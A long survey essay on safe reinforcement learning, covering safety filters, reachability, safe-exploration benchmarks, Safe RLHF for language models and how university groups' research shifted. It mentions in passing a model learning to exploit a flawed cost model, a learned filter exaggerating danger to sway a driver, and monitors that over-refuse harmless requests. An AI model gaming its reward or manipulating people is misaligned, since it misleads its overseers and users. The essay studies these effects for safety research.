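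The traditional way to solve the equation is to compute V at every point of a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a car described by its position and heading needs a million points. The Unitree G1, the humanoid robot in Li's thesis, has 29 joints, each with an angle and a speed, so it would need 10¹¹⁶ points. For such machines, researchers use reinforcement learning to approximate V. The exact V also satisfies the condition for a barrier function, and *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses this to steer a robot hand gently away from danger instead of taking over at the last moment.

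Shields, barrier functions and reachability normally start from a model of how the machine moves. Other methods start from a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe, and enlarge it as they learn where the danger lies. They often use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown quantity from measurements and gives a margin of error for each prediction.

Suppose a wheeled robot may drive only where the slipperiness of the floor is below 15, and it measures 10 where it stands. The model predicts 10 ± 4 for a spot one metre ahead. The worst case is 14, so that spot joins the safe set. The prediction for a spot two metres ahead is 10 ± 8, so the worst case is 18 and the robot may not drive there yet. After the robot drives one metre and measures 10 again, the prediction for the farther spot narrows to 10 ± 4, and that spot joins the safe set too. Many versions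 of the method also check that the robot can get back from each new spot. The method fails if the floor changes more abruptly than the designer assumed, for example at the edge of a puddle.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) compares several families of methods by what the designer must supply in advance. The table below draws partly on that comparison.

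| Method | What the designer must supply | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained MDP | A cost for each step and a budget | The average, usually only after training |
| Shield | A formal rule and a model of what it concerns | Every step, if the model is right |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid h | Every step, if the equations are right |
| Reachability | A set of failures, a model and a limit on disturbances | Every step, even under the worst disturbance allowed |
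| Growing safe set | Some safe states and a limit on how abruptly things change | Every step, with high probability |

Hashimoto and colleagues try to build a shield from recorded data without a full model of the system. They look for a set of states in which an agent can remain for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for example 99% for 100 steps. The designer still has to supply an initial safe set and features that describe the system's behavior. The guarantee also requires fresh data, so they offer the version that keeps updating the shield from data it has already used only as a practical template.

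Safe exploration requires prior knowledge, however clever the algorithm. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings has no reason to think any first move is safe, even standing still.

### Benchmarks for safe learning

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. Its simulated robots steer to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards that include fragile vases. Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was one of Safety Gym's three authors. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls Safety Gym one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning and says it supplies baseline algorithms as well as tasks.

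Safety Gym measures safety in the constrained-MDP sense. In OpenAI's own tests, a policy could spend 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode in unsafe contact and stay within the budget. A good score therefore doesn't show that a robot never hits anything. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that control engineers could use as well. It gives algorithms access to the equations of motion, which barrier functions and reachability methods need, and lets researchers repeat the same disturbances to compare methods fairly.

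OpenAI later archived Safety Gym's code. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at Peking University released a successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, which adds camera-based and multi-agent tasks. Both benchmarks were still in use in late 2026. Zhou and colleagues tried a neural-network version of their algorithm on a Safety Gym task, and Lin and colleagues used a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. Members of the Peking University group also applied constrained MDPs to language models, in a method called Safe RLHF.

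### A race car with a collision budget

The best recent example of safe exploration in its original sense is *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich. In it, a car has to learn to drive better without exceeding a safety limit in any episode, including the first. The algorithm accounts for uncertainty about how the car moves by planning for many possible versions of its dynamics at once.

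1. It draws a number of complete versions of the car's dynamics from a Gaussian process, so that each version is a plausible account of how the car responds to its controls.
2. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays below a slightly reduced budget in every version.
3. It also requires the policy to pass through enough situations where the model is still uncertain. Earlier methods usually paid the agent a bonus for this, which takes careful tuning.
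4. It runs the policy, uses the new data to correct the versions, and repeats. When no safe policy would teach it enough, it stops exploring and keeps the best safe policy.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that the final policy is close to the best one that the algorithm can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The algorithm will not find a better policy if every path to it passes through unsafe ones.

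The proof holds only if at least one of the sampled versions is close to the truth, which can take a very large number of samples. Suppose a sample has a 10% chance of being close enough in each of four state variables. Its chance of being close in all four is one in 10,000, and it takes about 30,000 samples to be 95% sure of getting a good one. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their simulations with Gaussian processes. That was enough to keep a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart within their budgets, whereas planning with only the average model exceeded them in both tasks.

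They then tested the idea on a real remote-controlled car that receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a target behind a pile of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres but not a crash. The researchers first recorded 25,000 steps, or about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but mediocre policy and trained the algorithm on these. Over the next 75 episodes, which they repeated with three random seeds, the car improved on the mediocre policy and its average cost stayed within the budget. A version that used only the average of its cost estimates had higher costs during training.

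This is a success for safe exploration, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Gaussian processes are too slow for a problem of this size, so the car used five neural networks instead, and Vignola and colleagues call this version an empirical heuristic. A person also had to return the car to the start after every episode.

### A bag of sweets and a humanoid

Defining a failure mathematically can be as hard as avoiding it. An engineer can easily define a collision, but no convenient equations describe how Skittles spill when a robot lifts an open bag by the wrong end. Nakamura and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Delft, replaced such equations with a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change that state.

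The researchers recorded 1,300 attempts with a real robot arm. In 1,000 of them, the arm moved at random. In 150 it lifted the bag without spilling any sweets, and in another 150 it spilled some. People labelled the images that showed a spill, and a second network learned to recognise these failures in the latent state, which gave the margin ℓ. The researchers then approximated V with reinforcement learning inside the world model, so this stage caused no real spills. In use, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and takes over if V would be too low.

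They tested the filter with a policy that had learned a dangerous way to lift the bag. Its demonstrators had sealed the bag first, so its training data contained no spills. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 it lost a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which lost one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it. The filter could also restrain a person controlling the arm remotely.

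A simulated task allowed a direct comparison with a method based on constrained MDPs. The robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over.

| Method, from Nakamura and colleagues | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, penalty in the reward | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Constrained-MDP filter, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
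| Constrained-MDP filter, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the risk limit of the constrained-MDP filter made the robot nearly useless and only slightly safer. The latent filter did better partly because it predicts failures before they happen. In one recorded failure, it classified failure as unavoidable at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the blocks fell at step 28.

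The filter is limited to what its world model has learned. It worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but not with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. When right turns were left out of the training data for a simulated car, the filter classified failure as unavoidable in every situation that required one. The training data must also include some failures, which is a problem when failures are more serious than spilled sweets. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no formal guarantee, because any of its learned parts may be wrong. Adding a new kind of failure also meant computing V again. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this limitation by making the failure an input to the filter, so that the user can change it while the robot runs.

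In November 2026, Li applied the same approach to the G1, which is 1.32 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms. The filter adjusts three commands, for forward speed, sideways speed and turning, and leaves control of the robot's 29 joints to the manufacturer's walking software. Li set up ten courses with a blue bin in the robot's way, and first tested filters trained only in simulation. He then trained them further on 157 recordings of the real robot under remote control.

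| Filter, from Li | Reached the goal, before and after further training | Hit the bin, before and after further training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 2, then 4 | 8, then 5 |
| Laser scanner | 5, then 7 | 3, then 1 |
| Both | 6, then 8 | 2, then 1 |

With only ten courses, a difference of one collision means little, but the camera was clearly much worse than the laser scanner. One collision in ten is a poor record for a method whose exact version guarantees none. Learned filters have extended reachability to problems the exact version cannot handle, but without the safety proof that made reachability attractive.

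### Did the field retreat into robotics and control?

The places where safe reinforcement learning researchers publish lend some support to the impression that the field withdrew from AI safety into engineering after ChatGPT. Nakamura and colleagues cite many papers from robotics and control meetings, including the conference Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC). Since 2024, reinforcement-learning researchers have also had their own Reinforcement Learning Conference, separate from the general machine-learning conferences, where much of the work is now on language models.

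Funding is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The US National Science Foundation started a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, but it covers any system with learned parts, not only robots. In their acknowledgements, Vignola and colleagues list a Swiss national research centre for automation among their funders, Nakamura and colleagues thank the National Science Foundation, and Hashimoto and colleagues thank Japanese public funders. None of the three papers lists an AI safety charity as a funder.

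Safe reinforcement learning was part of control engineering long before ChatGPT, which is evidence against the idea that it retreated there afterward. Altman's textbook appeared in 1999. Hashimoto and colleagues trace their safe sets to controlled invariance, a classical idea in control theory. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) dates the literature on safe reinforcement learning to the last two decades, so that literature began roughly ten years before the 2016 paper that put safe exploration on the AI safety agenda. L4DC began in 2019. Yuan and colleagues built their benchmark in 2021 to bring the control and reinforcement-learning communities closer together, which would have made little sense unless both were already working on the problem.

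The researchers also stayed in machine learning. Two direct predecessors of the Zurich algorithm appeared at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2025 and 2026. Theoretical work remains active too. The papers by Yu, Zhou, Zuo, Lin and their co-authors all date from September to November 2026. Most of them cite robots, cars or wireless networks as motivation and test their algorithms only in small simulations or not at all.

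The available publication counts cover reinforcement learning as a whole, so they can't show whether work on safe exploration in robotics grew or shrank. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found about 1,202 papers on reinforcement learning in 2025 at the conferences it tracked. The number had grown every year and was nearly nine times as high as at the start of the period studied. Papers on language models overtook those on reinforcement learning during 2024 and reached about 1,296 in 2025. The study links part of the growth in reinforcement learning to its use in training language models, so the total could rise even if work on safe robots shrank.

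The evidence fits a shift in AI companies' attention better than a general retreat from safe exploration. For a few years, people at these companies shared control engineers' interest in the subject. Amodei and colleagues included it in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, and OpenAI built the field's main benchmark. The companies then turned to language models, while the engineers carried on. They were able to because this work needs little computing power. Each of the Zurich group's simulated experiments took less than an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vignola and colleagues still cite the 2016 paper for the term "safe exploration" and use it in its original sense, for a machine that can do real damage while it learns.

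## Constraints and safety filters applied to language models

A constrained MDP can treat harmful text written by a language model as a cost. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a Peking University paper published at ICLR in 2024, was the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF, as far as its authors knew.

In ordinary RLHF, raters choose which answer is better overall. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so each rater has to decide how much each quality matters. Safe RLHF has raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

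1. Contractors label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. The researchers train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
3. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, while the Lagrangian method keeps the average cost within a budget by adjusting the multiplier λ during training.

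Rankings alone can't support a cost budget, because they leave an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. Dai and colleagues use the safety labels to fix that constant. They imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and harmful, give it a cost of 0, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to compare each real answer with it. A cost of 2 then means an 88% chance that a contractor would label the answer harmful.

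They put Alpaca-7B, a small model based on Meta's first LLaMA, through three rounds of this process. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training set. On the test prompts, many of them written to provoke harm, the share of answers that contractors flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose enough for the final model to win about 89% of comparisons with the original.

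The new labels and the attacks presumably account for part of this improvement. A comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, is a better test of the constraint itself. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as a multiplier that adjusted during training. GPT-4 judged this comparison, and all the models involved are long obsolete.

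### Who adopted it

Most of the follow-up work comes from universities and uses small models. *BeaverTails* (2023), the Peking group's dataset of separate helpfulness and harm judgements, was still the main test bed for two papers from the University of Massachusetts in 2026.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual alternatives to Safe RLHF as a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, or a heuristic mixture of several reward models. Its examples of mixtures include work from DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so these companies were using the kind of method that Safe RLHF was meant to replace. But the examples date from 2022 to 2024, and developers disclose little about their training, so a developer could be using a harm budget today without having said so.

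### Other uses of the multiplier

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues applied constraints to the rewards themselves. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, one for overlap with the wording of a reference reply and one for matching its intent, such as asking a question. As either reward increased during training, a separate quality score rose at first and then fell. They call the reward value at which the score starts to fall a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best combination of values differs from the two proxy points found separately.

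In one version of the method, training uses multipliers to hold both rewards at their best values while keeping the model as close as possible to the original. Moskovitz and colleagues report that constraints of this kind improved the quality score. But a developer must first find the turning points, which requires repeated access to a trustworthy measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other automatic measures instead of human ratings.

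Later methods find λ without adjusting it throughout training. The best policy under RLHF's KL penalty is the original model with its answers reweighted by a known formula, which here scores each answer by reward − λ × cost. A developer can therefore estimate that policy's average cost at any λ from samples of the original model, before training. Raising λ never raises this cost, so a simple search finds the right value.

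Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer (reward 2, cost 1) and a safe one (reward 0, cost −1) equally often, and the KL penalty's strength, β, is 1. The best policy gives the harmful answer 88% of the time at λ = 0, 50% at λ = 1 and 12% at λ = 2. If the developer will accept 10%, λ should be 2.1. The hospital robot's multiplier kept oscillating because a small change in λ switched the robot from one route to the other. The KL penalty makes the policy change gradually with λ, so the search for the right λ can converge.

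*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) computes λ this way and then trains the model once with λ fixed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also avoids a changing multiplier, using a fixed penalty instead.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method that applies λ while the model generates text, without changing its weights. In its simplest form, the model writes several answers and LARA returns the one with the highest reward minus λ × cost. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the search for λ gave 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the cost budget, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance of helpfulness and safety of the methods tested. Versions of LARA that steer the model token by token did worse, and the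 theory covers only complete answers.

Raising λ clearly changed the scores that the Peking group's reward and cost models gave the answers, but it barely changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same answers. GPT-4o-mini's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Peking models. The LARA paper argues that GPT-4o-mini conflates the two qualities and that the Peking models are the better judges. This is plausible, but the Peking models were trained on the same kind of data as LARA's own cost model.

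*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims to produce safe answers with a probability approaching one, without retraining the model. This guarantee is only as reliable as the test used to classify answers as safe.

### Budgets and rare disasters

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. They couldn't easily guarantee that with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. Suppose 99 answers out of 100 have a cost of −1 and the other has a cost of 50. The average is −0.49, which is within a budget of 0, even though one user in a hundred gets a terrible answer.

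*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says Safe RLHF lacks a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and adds one. But the constraint still applies to average cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each answer separately, so under its definition a very safe answer can't make up for a harmful one. Control theorists make the same distinction between soft and hard violation.

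*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* compares whole distributions of costs. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model's answers and of the original model's answers from lowest to highest, then compares them rank by rank. A developer can give the worst ranks more weight. The constraint adds up the improvements at ranks where the new model's cost is lower, but ignores ranks where it is higher. If the original's costs are −1, 0 and 10 and the new model's are −3, −2 and 12, an evenly weighted constraint counts the two decreases and ignores the rise from 10 to 12. Chittepu and colleagues say that such increases typically shrink towards zero by the end of training.

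| Training method, from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* | Safe answers, by the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on attack prompts | More harmful than Safe RLHF on attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, all ranks equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, weight rising towards the worst ranks | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, worst ranks only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

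The remaining comparisons on attack prompts were ties. Focusing on the worst cases seems to help only slightly, and the version that used only the worst ranks was less helpful than Safe RLHF. The cost model in the second column also supplied the training signal, whereas GPT-4o-mini judged the attack prompts, which were not used in training. On those prompts, the last version's advantage was smaller than the variation between training runs.

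### Robots that take instructions

In 2025 Peking University researchers brought constrained learning back to robots with SafeVLA, which adds safety constraints to the reinforcement learning of a vision-language-action (VLA) model. A VLA model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces a robot's movements.

*VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective and enforces no physical boundary once the robot is running, so it proposes a separate constraint layer that needs no training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the multiplier with reachability, learning from images whether the robot can still avoid failure. It trains the robot to do its task where failure is avoidable and to recover where failure is close. Across five benchmarks, its cumulative safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher.

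*ShieldVLA* gets its safety scores from a vision-language model that follows a written rubric, because not every image had been labelled for danger. A robot's unsafe states are therefore sometimes judged by a model rather than measured. Language models can also supply the rules. *From Words to Safety* (2025) uses one to translate a person's free-form instructions into formal constraints, which a conventional safety filter enforces while a robot navigates.

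### Steering a conversation away from danger

Andrea Bajcsy, a co-author of the work on the bag of Skittles, and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton wanted to put a safety filter around a chatbot. In their main example, a child whose parents are out asks how to make popcorn, and the chatbot suggests microwaving the kernels in a bowl. Neither the question nor the answer is harmful in itself, but the child might pick a metal bowl. A filter that anticipates this would change "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe bowl" before the child chooses one.

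*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) models a conversation between a person and an AI as a game. The state is the AI's internal representation of everything so far, the AI's actions are words, and an imaginary adversary chooses the worst response that a person could reasonably be expected to make. The paper defines the value of a state as in reachability analysis. Its filter lets the AI's proposed words through if a monitor finds that a fallback policy, which aims only to prevent harm, could still keep the person safe afterwards, and replaces them otherwise.

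Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a conversation which starts in a state the monitor correctly considers safe stays safe, whatever the chatbot was trying to do. The proof assumes that the AI's model of the conversation is right and that the person behaves within the expected limits. It also covers only the failures that the AI can infer, which may not be the real ones. In their example, the chatbot doesn't notice how a racist remark affects the user. The filter would count that conversation as safe.

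They then built a working version with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to act as both monitor and fallback, and called it ReGuard. In their main test, ReGuard read a written description of a simulated road and chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight.

| What steered the car, from Pandya and colleagues | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
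|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, trained on actual outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

An otherwise identical version of the model in the third row learned from the exact filter's verdicts instead of a language model's, and it succeeded 81.9% of the time. The language model's poor judgement of danger therefore explains most of the failures in that row. ReGuard was also overconfident. Its monitor recognised only 56% of the proposed actions from which it could not recover.

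Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that stops the simulation when it detects danger. That guardrail had the fewest failures, but the car reached its goal no more often than without it, and a real car at speed can't stop instantly. Combining the guardrail with a better driver hardly helped, because the guardrail checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to steer away.

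A shopping test used a spending limit instead of obstacles. The agent had to get a cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. If it wasted its early moves on cheap items, it could no longer succeed, much like a robot that brakes too late. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while three small Llama models each succeeded with four or five.

In the last experiment, the one closest to a conversation, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver played by another language model. The researchers told ReGuard which way to steer, so the experiment tested only how well it could persuade the driver. When it stepped in at dangerous moments, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, ReGuard emphasised the danger and put its suggestion in capitals, and the success rate rose from 26.4% to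 41.6%. A filter trained to change what people do might also learn to exaggerate.

Other groups apply similar ideas to text alone. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) scores each step of a model's written reasoning and inserts a phrase such as "Wait, think safely" when a step falls below a safety threshold. After a few early corrections, the later steps usually stayed safe. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate monitor that follows the whole conversation and advises the assistant. The monitor has to infer from the conversation whether the user means harm, and if it intervenes too often, the assistant refuses harmless requests.

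Guarantees over a whole conversation are much harder to get. If each turn has a 95% chance of staying safe against an attacker, multiplying these chances gives a 90% chance for two turns and 60% for ten. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) describes a case where this calculation can certify a 90% chance of safety for at most two turns. The real risk may be lower if a conversation that has been safe so far tends to stay safe.

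### Where the analogy with robots breaks down

ReGuard worked best where a program could measure failure as a distance or a sum of money. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that training it requires a simulator with reliable signals of what went wrong, and that many tasks for software agents lack such a simulator. There is also none for the harm that personal advice can do, such as ruining a marriage.

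Safe RLHF had no such signal, and the version of its cost model trained on all three rounds classified about 86% of test answers correctly. If it erred equally often on safe and harmful answers, and 25 of a model's 1,000 answers were harmful, it would flag about 21 of those 25, along with some 137 harmless ones. The four it missed would matter more, because training rewards a model for finding harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe. The human labels are also unreliable, since contractors agreed with one another on only 67% of safety judgements, whereas two engineers watching a robot would rarely disagree that often about whether it had hit a bin.

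The constrained objective and its multiplier carried over as a method, with nearly unchanged equations. But Safe RLHF handles only single exchanges and assigns one cost to each finished answer, so it doesn't have to plan ahead to avoid future costs, which is much of the purpose of a constrained MDP. Bajcsy and Fisac's filters do plan ahead. Their mathematics also carried over, but so far it has run only in small simulations, with a learned approximation replacing the exact calculation that the proof relies on.

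Safe exploration in the strict sense has mostly not carried over. In Safe RLHF, λ rises only after the model has written too many harmful answers. These did little damage because only the contractors saw them, and the Peking group organised regular meetings to relieve the contractors' stress. An agent that learned by trial and error on a company's live database would have to limit the damage from the start, as the race car in Zurich had to stay within its collision budget from the first episode. Developers can avoid this problem by training agents on copies, and roboticists increasingly do something similar. *SafeDojo* (2026), for example, trains VLA models inside a video world model that predicts the safety cost of their actions. This protects the real system during training, but it prepares the agent for that system only if the simulation is good.

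## What university groups kept and what they changed

The Princeton and Carnegie Mellon researchers who built a safety filter for language models still build filters for robots. Other university groups either continued their earlier research or adapted it to language models. Their publication lists and descriptions of their own work show fairly well which they did, although a paper's title indicates its subject more reliably than its method.

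### Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

Much of the older research, including the EPIC distance, came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which more recently produced AssistanceZero. Its founder, Stuart Russell, described the centre's first months after ChatGPT in *Progress Report* (2023). CHAI's students had published 32 papers in the year to April 2023. He grouped the centre's work that year under assistance games, recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation between agents, and the social impacts of AI, with no heading for language models. He called ChatGPT's release a turning point, but the opportunity he saw was for CHAI to pay more attention to regulation.

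Russell also objected to language models on principle. CHAI wants systems that people can prove to be safe, and he wrote that language models "are not designed in the traditional sense", because nobody knows the principles by which a trained network works. His example was a superhuman Go program that CHAI researchers had beaten with a strategy no human player would fall for. A researcher with this view has less reason than most to rebuild a research programme around language models.

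Some researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) worked on language models. CHAI's list of 2024 papers includes one by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman on reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. CHAI invited about 250 people to its 10th annual workshop in June 2026, and the call for posters suggested 15 topics. The first was "provably beneficial AI". The second, "LLM safety and guardrails", was the only one that named language models. Later topics included assistance games, formal verification and probabilistic programming, which means writing statistical models as computer programs. The call shows only which topics the organisers would welcome, so the posters people brought may have had a different focus.

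The students are better evidence that the old programme continues. CHAI's *Our People* lists 20 doctoral students, whose interests range from assistance games to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Six started in autumn 2023 or later, after ChatGPT came out. Two of the six list interpretability as an interest, and the other four list reinforcement-learning theory, human preferences, AI assistance or assistance games. One of those four, Mark Bedaywi, co-wrote the 2026 paper that proved how close an efficient algorithm can get to the best reward in a repeated assistance game.

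Several of these profiles are badly out of date. One describes a professor who "will be joining" Princeton in July 2018, and another lists a student who started in 2021 as a second-year. A third gives a former assistant director one employer in the heading and a different one in the text below. A profile is evidence of what someone wanted to study when they wrote it, which may have been years ago.

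CHAI's stated mission has barely changed. In late 2026, its *Our Research* still included the phrase "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles". The centre has kept its earlier programme and added language models to it.

### Nine other groups

CHAI and neighbouring labs at Berkeley also trained many researchers who now run groups elsewhere. Dorsa Sadigh, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jaime Fernández Fisac and Andrea Bajcsy earned their doctorates there, and Daniel Brown and Erdem Bıyık were postdoctoral researchers. They started from similar ideas, but their research went in very different directions.

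| Group | Before 2023 | In 2025–2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, Berkeley | Assistance games, reward inference | The same, plus language-model safety | Both |
| Fernández Fisac, Princeton | Safety filters for robots | The same, plus RLHF and dialogue | Both |
| Niekum, UMass Amherst | IRL, models of human preference | The same questions, for robots and language models | Both |
| Krause, ETH Zurich | Safe exploration | The same, plus training of language models | Both |
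| Yang, Peking University | Safe and multi-agent reinforcement learning | Safety constraints for language models and robots | Both |
| Brown, Utah | IRL for robots | Robots that learn from people, many of them medical | Kept |
| Bıyık, Southern California | Rewards from preferences | The same | Kept |
| Abate, Oxford | Theory of IRL, logical rules for agents | The same, with a little on language models | Mostly kept |
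| Hadfield-Menell, MIT | Assistance games, then interpretability | Evaluation of language models, AI policy | Recast |
| Sadigh, Stanford | Rewards from preferences | Robots that learn by imitation | Changed, but not for chatbots |

Fernández Fisac's group at Princeton is the clearest case of a group working on both robotics and language models. The Safe Robotics Laboratory's *Publications* page lists 13 peer-reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025, nearly all on shields, reachability and other ways to keep robots and cars safe around people. A recent one, written with the Toyota Research Institute, is about a filter for racing drivers. D'Oleire Uquillas explains in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track* that the filter has to prevent a crash without startling the driver. The page makes the group look more focused on robotics than it is, because it omits an RLHF paper that the laboratory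 announced in April 2026, in which raters judge an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Bajcsy's Intent Lab at CMU also works on both. It presented the adjustable robot filter AnySafe at a robotics conference in 2026, after working with Princeton on ReGuard, the language-model filter.

Scott Niekum directs a laboratory at UMass Amherst that works on problems "from large language models to robotics". He co-authored the 2022 paper proposing that people compare regret rather than total reward, and has continued to study what preferences mean. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave him $599,969 for this work. The reason given in NSF's award record, *RI*, is that RLHF usually relies on very strong assumptions about the meaning of preferences. A representative recent paper, from 2025, added a statistical guarantee to the safety constraint in RLHF.

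At ETH Zurich, Andreas Krause's group still works on safe exploration in its original sense. In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (NeurIPS 2025), by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, an agent assumes the worst about safety and the best about what it might learn. Huebotter, one of Krause's doctoral students, trains language models. *Test-Time Training Agents to Solve Challenging Problems* (Huebotter, 2025) describes training a model further on the task it has to solve, so that it can eventually manage tasks that were out of reach at the start. This work has some connection to the group's older research, though it isn't safety research itself. In 2024 Huebotter applied one theory, about which data are most worth collecting, to both safe optimisation and the fine-tuning of large neural networks.

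Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University applied constraints from safe reinforcement learning to language models with Safe RLHF in 2023, then brought them back to robots with SafeVLA in 2025.

Brown's group at Utah has stayed closest to robots. His 2020 thesis, supervised by Niekum, was on safe and efficient IRL. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (2025), a one-page summary of his research, describes a programme that could have come from 2019. The machine should track its uncertainty about what a person wants, act in a way that works under several possible rewards, and ask for more input when that uncertainty is too high. Lately his work on uncertainty has often involved surgical robots. His curriculum vitae, *Daniel S. Brown*, includes a 2025 paper on measuring such a robot's uncertainty about what it has learned. The three papers it lists for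 2026 are about teaching teams of robots by imitation, steering a neck brace with the wearer's gaze, and judging depth during surgery. None has IRL in its title, so it is slightly generous to say that even this group kept its earlier research.

Bıyık, at the University of Southern California, still works on learning rewards from preferences with fewer questions, the subject of his early work. LIRA Lab's *Publications* page includes a 2026 paper on it. A second 2026 paper, listed in LIRA Lab's *News*, presents Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots that learns from comparisons of their behaviour. Robotics researchers used comparisons before developers applied them to chatbots, and they now seem to be borrowing the idea of one large reward model for many tasks from chatbot developers.

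Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford has mostly kept its programme as well. In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology, *Prof Alessandro Abate*, he describes a broad initiative on "Safe RL" that includes IRL and agents bound by logical rules. His publication list on ML Anthology, *Abate, Alessandro*, includes a 2025 paper with Joar Skalse on what IRL can recover when people discount the future in unusual ways, several papers on safe or rule-following agents, and a 2026 paper on making reinforcement learning more stable when it trains language models to reason.

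### Two groups that moved on

Hadfield-Menell was first author of the papers that introduced assistance games and the off-switch game. He now runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, which lists eight papers for 2025. Only one, *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, is about assistance games, and it deals with goals that nobody has listed in advance. Most of the others evaluate language models or discuss policy. A typical one, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argues that evaluators learn more about a model if they can change its internals as well as its input.

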